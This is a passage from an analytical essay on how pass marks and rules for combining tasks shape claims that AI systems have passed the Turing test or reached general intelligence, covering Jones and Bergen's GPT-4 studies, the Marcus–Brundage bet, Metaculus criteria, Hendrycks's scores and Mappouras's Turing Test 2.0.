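Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) reports the complaint that Eugene's age and nationality helped to mask odd responses. The program's creator, Vladimir Veselov, said this was part of the design, because Eugene could claim to know anything, but his age made it reasonable that he did not know everything. Warwick and Shah reply that any program needs some character, and that Eugene did not reveal the basis of his character in most of the ten conversations. The persona still lowers the standard, because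 a judge who believes in it expects less of Eugene than of an adult native speaker.

The hidden people were also an undemanding comparison. The organisers paid them nothing and asked them only to be themselves without revealing their identities. One judge mistook a woman for a machine and gave her 20 marks out of 100 for humanlike conversation, but was unsure about Eugene. The paper does not report how often judges recognised the hidden people as human, the figure needed for a human comparison.

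The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates two questions that the 2014 announcement treated as one: whether a machine can keep an average interrogator from identifying it correctly more than 70 per cent of the time, and whether we should then conclude that it has some degree of thought or intelligence. Even on the organisers' count, Eugene's result bears mainly on the first question.

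### GPT-4 and three possible marks

Jones and Bergen's 2023 study discussed three pass marks: Turing's 30%, the 50% expected from guessing, and the rate at which interrogators judged real people to be human. Over 855 games, their best GPT-4 set-up was judged human 49.7% of the time, compared with 66% for real people. It passed Turing's mark, arguably passed the 50% mark, and fell short of the human rate. Jones and Bergen called the result ambiguous and planned a controlled experiment with the criteria fixed in advance.

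Jones and Bergen (2024) carried out the test in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and assigned them at random. Each interrogator had one five-minute text conversation with one witness, which was a person, GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5, or ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. There were about 100 games with each type of witness. Interrogators judged the witness to be human in 67% of games with people, 54% with GPT-4, 50% with GPT-3.5 and 22% with ELIZA.

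Jones and Bergen set the pass mark at chance, or 50%, but a small or careless experiment can fail to detect a real difference from chance. In an experiment with only 20 games, a machine that fooled 7 interrogators, or 35%, would be statistically indistinguishable from chance. Jones and Bergen therefore also required ELIZA to score clearly below 50%, to show that the experiment could detect a poor imitation. ELIZA met this condition, and GPT-4 passed because its own score was not clearly below 50%. The condition rules out an experiment that detects nothing, but a gap as large as ELIZA's is easy to find, and the experiment could still have missed a smaller one. GPT-4's true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 44% to 63%.

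A score of 50% also means less in this game than it seems to. Since each interrogator meets only one witness, the score depends partly on how ready people are to answer "human". A better check is whether they say it as often about the machine as about a person, and here they did not. The gap between 54% and 67% was statistically significant. An interrogator who met people and GPT-4 equally often would have been right in 67% of the games with people and 46% of those with GPT-4, which averages 56.5%. So interrogators could tell GPT-4 from people slightly better than chance, although they were no better than chance at spotting GPT-4 when they met it. (In the three-party game, where the interrogator questions both and must choose one, 50% does mean that the two are indistinguishable.)

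Parity with people is therefore the better mark for the two-party game, but it has problems. The two tasks differ, because a machine has to deceive while a person only has to be honest. The human score is also unstable. Jones told Communications of the ACM that players who expect models to do well are more likely to mistake a person for a human-sounding model. As models improve, the human score can fall and lower the mark, although the same suspicion should also make things harder for the machine. Jones also said it was unclear what score a chatbot would need to win.

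*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), the published version, adds a replication with undergraduates as players. With the same prompt, the newer model GPT-4o reached 77%, while people scored 71%. GPT-4o had reached both chance and parity with people, so it was no longer necessary to choose between them as the pass mark. The rise from 54% to 77% may not be entirely due to a better model, however, because the players had also changed.

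| Mark | ELIZA (22%) | GPT-3.5 (50%) | GPT-4 (54%) | GPT-4o (77%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, from Turing's prediction | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Chance, 50% | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Parity with people (67%, or 71% in the replication) | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The 1950s figure looks particularly weak in this comparison, since a 1960s chatbot came within eight percentage points of it. The abstract also became more cautious. In 2024 it described the results as the first robust demonstration that a system could pass a two-player Turing test, and in 2025 it added the qualification "on some interpretations". Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) finds that people still disagree about whether language models have passed, and that those who believe the models passed disagree about whether this shows intelligence.

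### Whether every mark is arbitrary

The verdict on GPT-4 changes between rows of that table, though the model is the same throughout. This raises the question of whether all pass marks are arbitrary. Two specialists in educational testing, Gene Glass and James Popham, argued about this in 1978, when many American states were introducing minimum competency tests for school pupils.

Glass reviewed the methods then in use, including Angoff's, and concluded that each was either openly arbitrary or rested on arbitrary premises. Judges can disagree, and different methods can produce very different pass marks for the same test. Glass did not believe that anyone could identify a level of skill that separates the competent from the incompetent, and thought it more sensible to ask whether pupils' performance was getting better or worse.

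Popham replied that an "arbitrary" decision can be either capricious or simply a matter of judgement. Pass marks are arbitrary in the second sense, but careful people with good information can still choose them well. Similarly, no calculation shows that adulthood starts at 18, but a law that set it at 6 would be plainly wrong.

Popham is right about the word, but his reply works best where experience can correct the judgement. A licensing authority can look up the accident records of drivers who only just passed. If these are much worse than average, the mark is probably too low. A mark for general intelligence as OpenAI's charter defines it could perhaps be checked similarly, by looking at how well systems just above the mark do real jobs. It is much less clear what would show that a mark for "human-level" intelligence was too low, so Glass's objection still has considerable force there.

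Philosophers call a related problem vagueness. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. In the same way, one more right answer never seems to turn a system without general intelligence into one that has it. This problem is separate from the disagreement over definitions, because two people could agree completely on what they mean by general intelligence and still find no natural place to draw the line.

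Some philosophers, notably Timothy Williamson, think a word like "heap" has a sharp boundary but that we cannot know where it is. Others think statements about borderline cases are true to a degree. Supervaluationists say that a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, and that a statement is true if it is true on all of them.

An examiner can use the last idea without deciding which theory is correct. If a system gets the same verdict under every reasonably defensible mark, the exact mark does not matter. ELIZA fails and GPT-4o passes under all three marks in the table. The verdict on GPT-4 depends on which mark is chosen, so anyone who reports it should also state the mark. Vagueness makes the exact number somewhat arbitrary, but some numbers are still better than others.

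### What a defensible mark requires

Someone who proposes a pass mark should be able to explain why it isn't ten points higher. If the mark is based on human scores, the explanation has to cover who took the test, how many people there were, how much their scores varied and what reason they had to try. If the mark is based on a borderline candidate, the explanation has to describe that candidate clearly enough that separate panels arrive at similar marks. If a decision depends on the verdict, the consequences of a wrong pass and a wrong fail also matter.

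It helps to try the mark on candidates who should clearly pass or fail. ELIZA should fail, and most people from the reference group should pass unless the mark is deliberately set above what most of them can do. The rules must also cover doubtful cases, such as the judges who answered "unsure" in 2014.

The pass mark has to be set before the test. In 2023 Jones and Bergen had three marks to choose from and already knew which of them GPT-4 had reached, so someone could have chosen chance to get a pass or parity to get a fail, and defended either choice reasonably. In 2024 they named chance in advance, without knowing which verdict it would produce. But a mark set early can still be a bad one. Warwick had used the 30% mark since at least 2008, so he did not invent it for Eugene, but it still rested on a misreading of Turing.

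People also raise the standard after a machine has met it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* quotes a friend of the writer who thinks most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike in intelligence, or even superhuman. The Conversation also warns against changing the goalposts. The warning is fair if a critic accepted a mark and then asked for a higher one once a system reached it, but less fair if the pass showed that the test did not measure what people had thought. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the sensible response was to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence, because raising the mark would not have made it a better one.

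## Combining many tasks into one verdict

A pass mark applies to a single score, but a claim of general intelligence covers many tasks, so the examiner has to choose a rule for combining the results into one verdict. The rule can require a candidate to pass every task, any one task, or at least *k* of the *n* tasks, or to reach a certain average score. In many countries a learner driver has to pass both a theory test and a road test, so driving well doesn't make up for failing the theory test. A decathlete can make up for a poor javelin throw with a good high jump, because the final score is the sum of the points from all ten events.

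### The arithmetic of the four rules

Suppose a test has ten tasks and a system has a 0.8 probability of solving each one, regardless of how it does on the others. The probability that it solves all ten is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%. Under the "any" rule it fails only if it gets all ten wrong, which has a probability of 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million.

The probability of passing at least eight of the ten tasks is the sum of the probabilities of passing exactly eight, nine and ten. There are 45 ways to choose the two tasks that the system fails, so the probability of passing exactly eight is 45 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.302. The probability of passing exactly nine is 10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 0.268. Adding the 0.107 for all ten gives 0.678, or about 68%.

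If each task earns either one point or none, requiring an average of at least 0.8 is the same as requiring a score of at least 0.8 on eight of the ten tasks, so the probability of passing is also 68%. The two rules can give different verdicts when tasks earn partial credit. A system that scores 1.0 on seven tasks and 0.4 on the other three averages 0.82, but it reaches 0.8 on only seven tasks. A system that scores 0.8 on eight tasks and zero on two reaches 0.8 on eight tasks, but it averages only 0.64.

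| Chance of solving each task | Passes all ten | Passes at least eight | Passes any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5% | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 68% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

The "all" rule tends to produce false fails. To have a 90% chance of passing all ten tasks, a system needs about a 99% chance on each. The "any" rule tends to produce false passes. A system with only a 10% chance on each task would still pass 65% of the time. Turing Test 2.0, a recent proposal, uses the "any" rule. The number of tasks also matters. With twenty tasks instead of ten, the system with an 80% chance on each would pass them all only about 1% of the time.

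### When the tasks are not independent

These figures assume that success on one task is independent of success on another, which is rarely true of real tasks. In the extreme case, all ten tasks depend on the same skill, and the system solves either all of them or none. Its chance of passing is then 80% under every rule, and the ten tasks provide no more evidence than one.

A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose every task involves a long document, and we don't know whether the system handles long documents well. If it does, it has a 0.95 chance of passing each task, and if it doesn't, a 0.65 chance. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the overall chance of passing each task is still 0.8. But the chance of passing all ten rises from 11% to 31%, while the chance of passing at least eight falls slightly, from 68% to 63%.

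Dependence between tasks can also have the opposite effect. A system with time for only eight of the ten tasks, chosen at random, might solve those eight every time. Its chance of solving each task would still be 0.8, but it would always pass under the "at least eight" rule and never under the "all" rule. An examiner therefore can't work out the verdict from separate success rates alone, and has to give the same system all the tasks and record which ones it solves together.

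### The Marcus–Brundage list

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage chose a *k*-of-*n* rule for the bet they made in December 2024. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it cannot, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. They left out physical tasks so that progress in robotics would not decide the bet. They describe the first four tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, the next two as expert work and the last four as the limit of what the most proficient humans can do.

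| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, summarise it without inventing anything and answer questions about it; do much the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
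| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

A system that does every task in the first two rows still needs two from the last row to reach eight. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The objection is fair if the list is used as a definition of AGI. It is weaker against the bet, which treats eight successes only as strong evidence of generality, so a general system could still achieve fewer.

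The tasks are not independent. Three of them, on films, biographies and legal briefs, forbid invented facts. A model that couldn't avoid inventing facts would fail all three, so it could not pass eight tasks even if it passed all the others. The two tasks on books and screenplays also have a lot in common.

One of the ten tasks, the proof task, has its own "all" rule. After a mathematician raised concerns about the task, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics and required success on twenty papers out of twenty. If a system had a 95% chance of success on each paper, and these chances were independent, it would succeed on all twenty only 36% of the time.

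The bet also allows more than one system. The tasks should not need ten completely separate systems, but Marcus and Brundage do not say whether two or three would be acceptable. The number allowed could decide the result, since two systems that each solve five different tasks would complete all ten together, though each would fail badly alone. Developers may tailor a system to a task within a modest budget, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A panel of judges will decide the outcome and can credit a task as feasible even if nobody has built a system to do it.

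On the day OpenAI released Astra, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it impressive but expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Three days later he estimated that it might meet one or two of the ten criteria, according to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI. Astra would still fail if it met three times as many, though this is a bettor's estimate and not a ruling by the judges. The published results bear most directly on two tasks. Astra did very well on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but the task covers "almost any" video game, and most are much more complex. It also helped to formalise the Navier–Stokes proof, but the other task requires twenty proofs.

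### Metaculus's criteria

The forecasting site Metaculus, where people predict the dates of future events, uses the "all" rule. In an early wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* requires "a single unified software system" to do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to
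- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admissions test, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be able to explain its answers and report on its progress in the game, so that nobody can meet the criteria by combining four specialised programs. The developers can either demonstrate such a system or credibly state that it meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

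The "all" rule is less severe with four criteria than it would be with ten. A system with an independent 0.8 chance of meeting each of the four would pass 41% of the time. But a single badly chosen criterion can still decide the verdict. Metaculus says that a typical college-educated person could easily meet all four, yet one requires a 75th-percentile SAT score, which three-quarters of the students who take the test don't reach. The limit on training data is a bigger problem. If a model is trained on a large part of the internet, its training data probably includes more than ten SAT exams, so it could fail even if its mathematics were excellent.

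Metaculus later renamed the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. It has a more demanding companion, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies for a prediction market. Again, one unified system has to meet every criterion, including a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio in which the judges try to expose the machine. According to the question, "at least some humans" can meet each criterion, which leaves open whether any one person could meet them all.

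### Ten areas with equal weight

Hendrycks and colleagues add up scores across their ten areas instead of counting passes.

| Area (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
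| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

These figures are estimates rather than the output of an automatic test. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, and anyone can grade a system by hand and publish a different total. In August 2026, the project's website still listed no other totals.

The total depends on the weight given to each area. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but 28 of the 70 points for everything else. If those three areas counted for half the total instead of 30%, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 68%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

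A total can also hide a complete failure in one area. A system with full marks in nine areas and zero for storing long-term memories would score 90%, the same as a system that scored 90% in every area. Hendrycks and colleagues, who give this example, say the first system would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do, and they recommend reporting the scores in all ten areas as well as the total.

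Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that strengths can disguise weaknesses in practice. Developers make up for missing long-term memory by giving a model a very long text, which is costly and does not scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. They also connect models to search tools to reduce invented facts, but this does not give the model a memory of its own experience. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality. That seems too harsh where the workaround is reliable, since people also depend on notes and libraries. Workarounds at least help with the task, whereas in a total score, points for calculus can replace points for memory even though calculus does not help a system remember.

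The comparison of intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts fits poorly with adding up scores. If the weakest part set the limit, the overall score should be the lowest of the ten, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero. That score would not show any of the progress between them, just as the total does not show the gap in memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the problem in their verdict, though, because only 100% counts as AGI. A system must get full marks in every area to average 100%, so their rule is really an "all" rule, and the 90% system fails. This makes the pass mark very strict. They say that 100% represents someone highly proficient in every area tested, including musical judgement and reaction time, and not just a person with a college degree. Many well-educated adults would presumably fall short, although the definition is based on them. A less strict rule could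 combine an average with a minimum, for instance 90% overall and at least seven points out of ten in each area.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, generalize the argument about averages. Two systems can have the same average even though one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They propose arranging the tasks by difficulty and plotting how often a system succeeds at each level. A system that solves nearly everything up to some level and little beyond it is predictable, and in their terms more general than one whose successes are scattered. Their formula can give a higher score to a system that solves only the easiest tasks than to one that solves tasks at every level, because it measures how tightly the successes cluster. The score therefore has to be read together with the level of difficulty that the system can reach.

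### Whether a common factor justifies one number

Psychologists can justify summarising many abilities in one number because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that a single factor, which he called *g*, lies behind this tendency. If the same holds for AI models, a single score might summarise their abilities fairly well too.

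In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for such a factor by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. He collected published scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the scores were missing. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common to compare every pair. All 28 correlations were positive, with an average of 0.82 (1 would be a perfect correlation).

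He then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Nineteen models had complete scores on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. One component accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with 40–60% in typical human test results. It weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so for these models the common factor is nearly a plain average of the scores.

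Some of that 90% reflects release dates, since newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over release dates, the share fell to 77%. That was still well above what he got by shuffling the scores at random, so steady progress doesn't fully explain the common factor. He also cites Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 models, in which one factor explained about 66% of the variation. They preferred to call that factor achievement rather than intelligence.

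The evidence for the "fall" in Krakauer's title is weaker. The common factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released in the next six months. He attributes the drop to laboratories specialising in different techniques. But each period contains only seven models with complete scores, and correlations also weaken when models come close to full marks on a benchmark. Only four later models had complete scores, on four benchmarks, and the common factor explained 64% of the variation among them. He treats the apparent second factor among these models as suggestive because four are too few to test it.

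Krakauer also finds that most of the correlations turn negative once he removes the common factor, and concludes that models gain in one skill at the expense of another. But subtracting a model's general level from its scores produces much of this negative correlation automatically, because the remainders must be positive on some benchmarks and negative on others. With five equally weighted benchmarks, the remaining correlations should average about −0.25 even if no skill comes at the expense of another, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The pattern among them may still be meaningful, since competition mathematics still correlates positively with science, and school arithmetic with coding.

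Even a very strong common factor would not justify a verdict of general intelligence, because correlations only describe differences between models. If every model scored zero on a test, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 both did on storing long-term memories, the test would not correlate with anything, and an analysis like Krakauer's would have to leave it out. The factor could then explain nearly all the variation on the remaining tests while every model lacked the same basic ability. Krakauer's five benchmarks also mostly test the sort of academic work on which GPT-5 earned 29 points out of 30.

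The factor also doesn't provide a pass mark. Krakauer rescales it so that the weakest of the 19 models, Llama 2 70B Chat, scores 0 and the strongest, o1-preview, scores 100. A score of 100 therefore means only that no model in the sample did better. GPT-4 scores 58 on this scale, while Hendrycks and colleagues give it 27%.

Dhar and colleagues argue that an average does not need a common factor behind it to be useful. A company that wants a model to handle customer emails and invoices can weight the two tasks by how often they come up, and the average will be useful to it even if skill at one is unrelated to skill at the other. A verdict of general intelligence isn't tied to a particular job that could determine the weights.

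## Turing Test 2.0: a verdict from any single success

Marcus and Brundage ask for eight successes out of ten, and Hendrycks and colleagues ask for full marks in ten areas. Georgios Mappouras, a computer engineer in Silicon Valley, asks for only one success in *Turing Test 2.0* (2025). He argues that a system has general intelligence if it can develop a new ability of any kind from information it already holds. A system that does this once passes, however many other tests it fails.

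### Functional and non-functional information

Mappouras divides the information in a system into two kinds. *Functional information* is what the system can use to do something, and *non-functional information* is what it holds but cannot use. His favourite example is Newton and the apple. Everyone knew that things fall, but Newton worked out that objects attract each other and could then predict how the planets move.

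In *Irreducible Intelligence* (2026), an interview on the podcast Intelligent Design the Future, Mappouras traces the idea to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room and follows instructions for arranging Chinese characters. His written replies are so good that people outside think he understands Chinese. Mappouras imagines someone passing him a note, in Chinese, with the password that unlocks the door. The man could write a sensible reply, but he would stay locked in because he wouldn't understand the note.

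A system can be in one of three states. In the *static* state, its functional information stays the same. In the *training* state, its functional information grows because someone else supplies more. If one person can use a hammer and another can use a screwdriver, each can teach the other, but then they have nothing left to teach. In the *generating* state, the system turns its own non-functional information into functional information. Mappouras defines general intelligence as the ability to do this. A system reaches the *General Intelligence Threshold* when it demonstrates this ability by completing, without outside help, a task it previously could not complete.

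To build a test, an examiner chooses a task *T* and identifies three sets of information. *F* is the system's functional information at the start, *N* is its non-functional information, and *i* is what the system still has to learn to use before it can complete *T*. The test must follow three rules:

1. *i* ⊆ *N*: the system already holds the missing information, but only in a form that it cannot use.
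2. *i* ∩ *F* = ∅: none of the missing information is functional yet.
3. Nobody gives the system new information during the test, through training or in any other way.

Mappouras illustrates the rules with Turing's work on Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. Turing is the system, and the task is to decode messages efficiently. *F* includes how the machine encrypts a message, and *N* includes the intercepted messages. The missing information *i* is that some word patterns recur often, which greatly reduces the work. Turing could not have discovered this if the intercepted messages had contained no such patterns.

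In Mind Matters News' *A New Test to Measure Understanding in AI Models* (2025), Mappouras describes a system that can find an item in a list only by checking the entries one by one. If it learns that the list is in order, it might work out that it can look in the middle, discard half the list and repeat. To pass, it must still be able to do this a year later, so one lucky answer isn't enough. One success means one new ability that the system can use reliably, though Mappouras doesn't say how reliably.

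Failing a test does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, because it might pass the same test later or pass a different one. Mappouras says only that there is no evidence of general intelligence until the system passes.

### The clock and the stop sign

Mappouras tried two tests on ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta AI (running Llama 4). He first asked each chatbot questions to check that it had the necessary information, and then asked it for a picture.

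| | Clock | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | How an analogue clock shows the time, and where the hands are at half past six | What shape a typical stop sign is, and what a hexagon looks like |
| Answers | All correct | All correct |
| Task | "Generate an image of an analogue clock that shows half past six" | "Generate an image of a hexagon shaped traffic stop sign" |
| Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 | Failed, even with the questions first and corrections afterwards | Failed, whatever the earlier conversation; most signs stayed octagonal |
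| GPT-4o in a new chat | Failed | Failed |
| GPT-4o after the questions and corrections | Sometimes drew a clock with a single hand, pointing at 6 | Sometimes correct, but failed again in a new chat |

He chose half past six because most clocks in online pictures show ten past ten or ten to three, which people consider the most attractive positions. Most of the clocks the chatbots drew also showed these times. He chose a hexagon because a web search finds very few hexagonal stop signs. He inferred that the models had probably not learned to draw either picture directly from their training data. He tried other requests, such as a triangular computer screen and a car with five wheels, but left out the results because the chatbots failed these as well.

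Mappouras says he made multiple attempts but gives no numbers, so nobody can estimate a success rate. He also broke his own third rule when he explained to the chatbots what was wrong with their pictures. This makes the failures of Grok, Gemini and Llama slightly more convincing, since they failed even with help, but a correct picture from ChatGPT after such help could not have counted as a pass.

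"Turing Test 2.0" concludes that the models show "zero understanding of their own responses". Its own framework does not support this, because under that framework failing a test proves nothing. The trials show that four chatbots could say exactly where a clock's hands go but could not reliably draw them there. That is still strange, since we expect a person who can do the first to be able to do the second.

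### Image models since then

Some models can now draw the clocks. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked image models for a row of three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. When the prompt gave the times in digits, the 20 current models in the study drew all three clocks correctly in 34% of the images and got 43% of the individual clocks right. Two models, GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst, drew every requested time correctly. Three others showed 10:10 on every clock, whatever time the prompt requested.

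Cazzaniga also tried prompts that described the position of each hand, for example that the minute hand points exactly at the 7. Following such a prompt requires no knowledge of how clocks work, but the success rate was no better, at 30%. When he added a drawing of the correct dials, the rate rose to 75%, and one of the three models that had always drawn 10:10 got all nine of its images right. So at least some of the models that failed could draw the hands at the requested angles, but had difficulty getting those angles from words.

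Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, reached much the same conclusion about older models. Four of these models drew both hands within 6° of the requested time on fewer than 1% of clocks. The researchers then adapted one of the four to receive the angles of the hands as numbers and trained it on clocks with known angles. The adapted model succeeded on 63–78% of clocks, depending on who or what read them. Few people would say that this training had given the model general intelligence.

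Mappouras could fairly reply that turning words into angles is what he means by making information functional, but failing to do that is much narrower than having no understanding of clocks. Plenty of people can describe a horse accurately but cannot draw one. The case for the test is even weaker if a chatbot sends its drawing requests to a separate image generator, because then one program has the knowledge and another does the drawing. Mappouras himself noticed that ChatGPT's two clocks differed so much in style that different processes might have produced them.

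There is less evidence about stop signs. The closest experiment, *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), gave ChatGPT three chances to draw each of a series of unusual objects, with an explanation of the mistake after each wrong attempt. ChatGPT failed on 11 of them in November 2024. In July 2025 it did much better but still made mistakes.

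### The single-discipline and generational tests

Mappouras expected this sort of progress. Developers can fill a gap by training a model on pictures of clocks at other times, but a model that learned from those pictures would break the second rule. He therefore proposed two more tests that do not rely on finding gaps, but he has not run either.

In the *single-discipline test*, developers train a model on one subject, using only what people knew at some past date. A model trained only on music written up to about 1800 would pass if it produced a later kind of music, which examiners can look for because they know what came next. In Mind Matters News' *The Challenge of Definitively Proving Creativity in AI* (2025), Mappouras suggests doing the same with the physics of Newton's time, and would accept any later discovery, however small. He admits that it would be hard to collect everything people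 knew at a given date, and easy to include later knowledge by accident. A pass could also be hard to recognise. Some twentieth-century composers used chance to write music, so a program that picked notes at random might seem to pass.

In the *generational test*, one model produces all the training data for a second model, which may do the same for a third, and so on. The models pass if a later one can complete a task that the first could not. Researchers have trained models this way for other reasons and found that the models tend to get worse, an effect called *model collapse*. Adding human data can prevent the collapse, but it breaks the test's third rule. Mappouras calls the generational test probably the ultimate test, and thinks a pass would put general intelligence beyond doubt.

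### The case for the proposal

Turing Test 2.0 needs no human benchmark, so an examiner doesn't have to decide which humans to test or how to motivate them. Mappouras objects that most tests concentrate on things people do well. Machines are far better than people at repeating an action exactly or recalling old information without loss, but nobody treats this as a sign of general intelligence. His test would apply equally to an alien species, which would pass if its members once used stone tools and had since worked out for themselves how to use iron.

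The test also checks for new abilities instead of stored skills. Euclid showed intelligence if he invented his algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, but a program does not show intelligence by running it. An ordinary arithmetic test cannot distinguish the two. Deep Blue's chess would not count either, because its programmers gave it the ability to play. People who practise IQ tests can raise their scores without becoming more intelligent, which is a problem for any test that rewards familiar skills. The focus on new abilities is the best part of the proposal, and it should appeal to anyone who worries that language models only repeat what people have written.

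Mappouras also hopes to avoid an arbitrary pass mark. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that the four academics who argued in *Nature* that general intelligence is already here consider any exact threshold for it arbitrary. Mappouras asks only whether a system can produce a new ability at all, rather than placing systems on a scale. But abilities also come in degrees. He called ChatGPT's one-handed clock "somewhat correct", and someone has to decide how correct a clock must be and how many attempts out of twenty must succeed.

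### Problems with the second rule

Nobody outside the companies can check whether the missing information was already functional, because the companies do not publish their training data in full. Mappouras has to guess from what is rare on the web, but rare images can still be in the training data. Children's worksheets on telling the time, for example, include many clocks set to times other than ten past ten. The rule has also become harder to apply now that the clock test is well known. If GPT 2.5 Sunburst draws half past six correctly, you could not tell from the picture whether it worked out how to do so or its developers gave it thousands of labelled clocks (a form of contamination).

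Even if testers had full access to the training data, a model whose internal settings do not change could never pass if *F* includes everything the system can already do. If such a model draws the clock correctly in every new chat, it must have been able to do so before anyone asked. The ability was therefore already in *F*, and the test was invalid.

If *F* includes only what somebody directly taught the system, very simple programs can pass. A route-finding program given the plan of a maze can work out the way through and store it. Nobody taught it the route, and it can use the route reliably from then on. Mappouras would presumably say that its programmers taught it to find routes, so this is only an old ability applied to a new maze. A sceptic could say much the same about a language model that combines information about clocks with information about drawing. The rules need to distinguish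 a new ability from a new use of an old one, but they give no way to do so.

These problems are worse because anyone can invent another test and a single pass is final, no matter how many tests the model later fails. If each test had a 1% chance of a false pass, a hundred independent tests would produce at least one about 63% of the time. Requiring consistent success rules out most lucky guesses, but it doesn't help when testers are wrong about what was in the training data, since a model that has seen many hexagonal stop signs can draw one every time.

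### Open problems in mathematics

An unsolved problem is a much better test, because the training data cannot contain its solution. Robert J. Marks, who interviewed Mappouras for the podcast and doubts that computers will ever be creative, suggested that solving one would be indisputable proof of creativity. Mappouras agreed, but said people could always question whether someone else had found the proof first and put it online. Mind Matters' *Measuring Machine Intelligence Using Turing Test 2.0* gives the Riemann hypothesis and the Collatz conjecture as examples, and adds that the insight must not be traceable to earlier text or to human scaffolding.

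The proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 is an obvious candidate. Suppose it is correct and solves an open problem. The first rule is awkward to apply because a model cannot state the missing idea in advance, whereas the chatbots could with the clock. The idea is in *N* only in the sense that it follows from known mathematics. Mappouras would probably accept this, since the patterns in the Enigma messages were also there for someone to find. The proof probably meets the second rule, because mathematicians had worked on the equations for a long time and would have been unlikely to overlook a complete proof, although parts of it might already have been in print.

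The third rule would require a full record of how the model reached the proof. Outsiders would have to know whether mathematicians suggested the approach, whether the model could search the web, and whether OpenAI trained it further on the problem. Even a program that checks each step might count as outside help, because Mappouras excludes feedback as well as new training data. The model should also be able to reuse its new method on related problems, since one proof doesn't show a lasting ability.

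A correct proof by a model working alone would meet the rules about as well as anything could, but the model that passed would be OpenAI's internal model, not Astra.

### Whether one new ability is general

Such a model would be extraordinarily good at mathematics, but it might still be unable to store new long-term memories. It would then have general intelligence according to Mappouras but not according to Hendrycks and colleagues.

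A much older program shows the difficulty better. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, started by making random moves at backgammon, learned from games against itself and came close to the level of the best human players. Each improvement changed the games it learned from next. If Tesauro had saved copies along the way, the later ones could have beaten opponents that the first could not, which is roughly what the generational test requires, even though the program could only play backgammon. The rules of backgammon were in the program from the start, so they belong to *F*, and finding out who had won does not count as receiving outside information.

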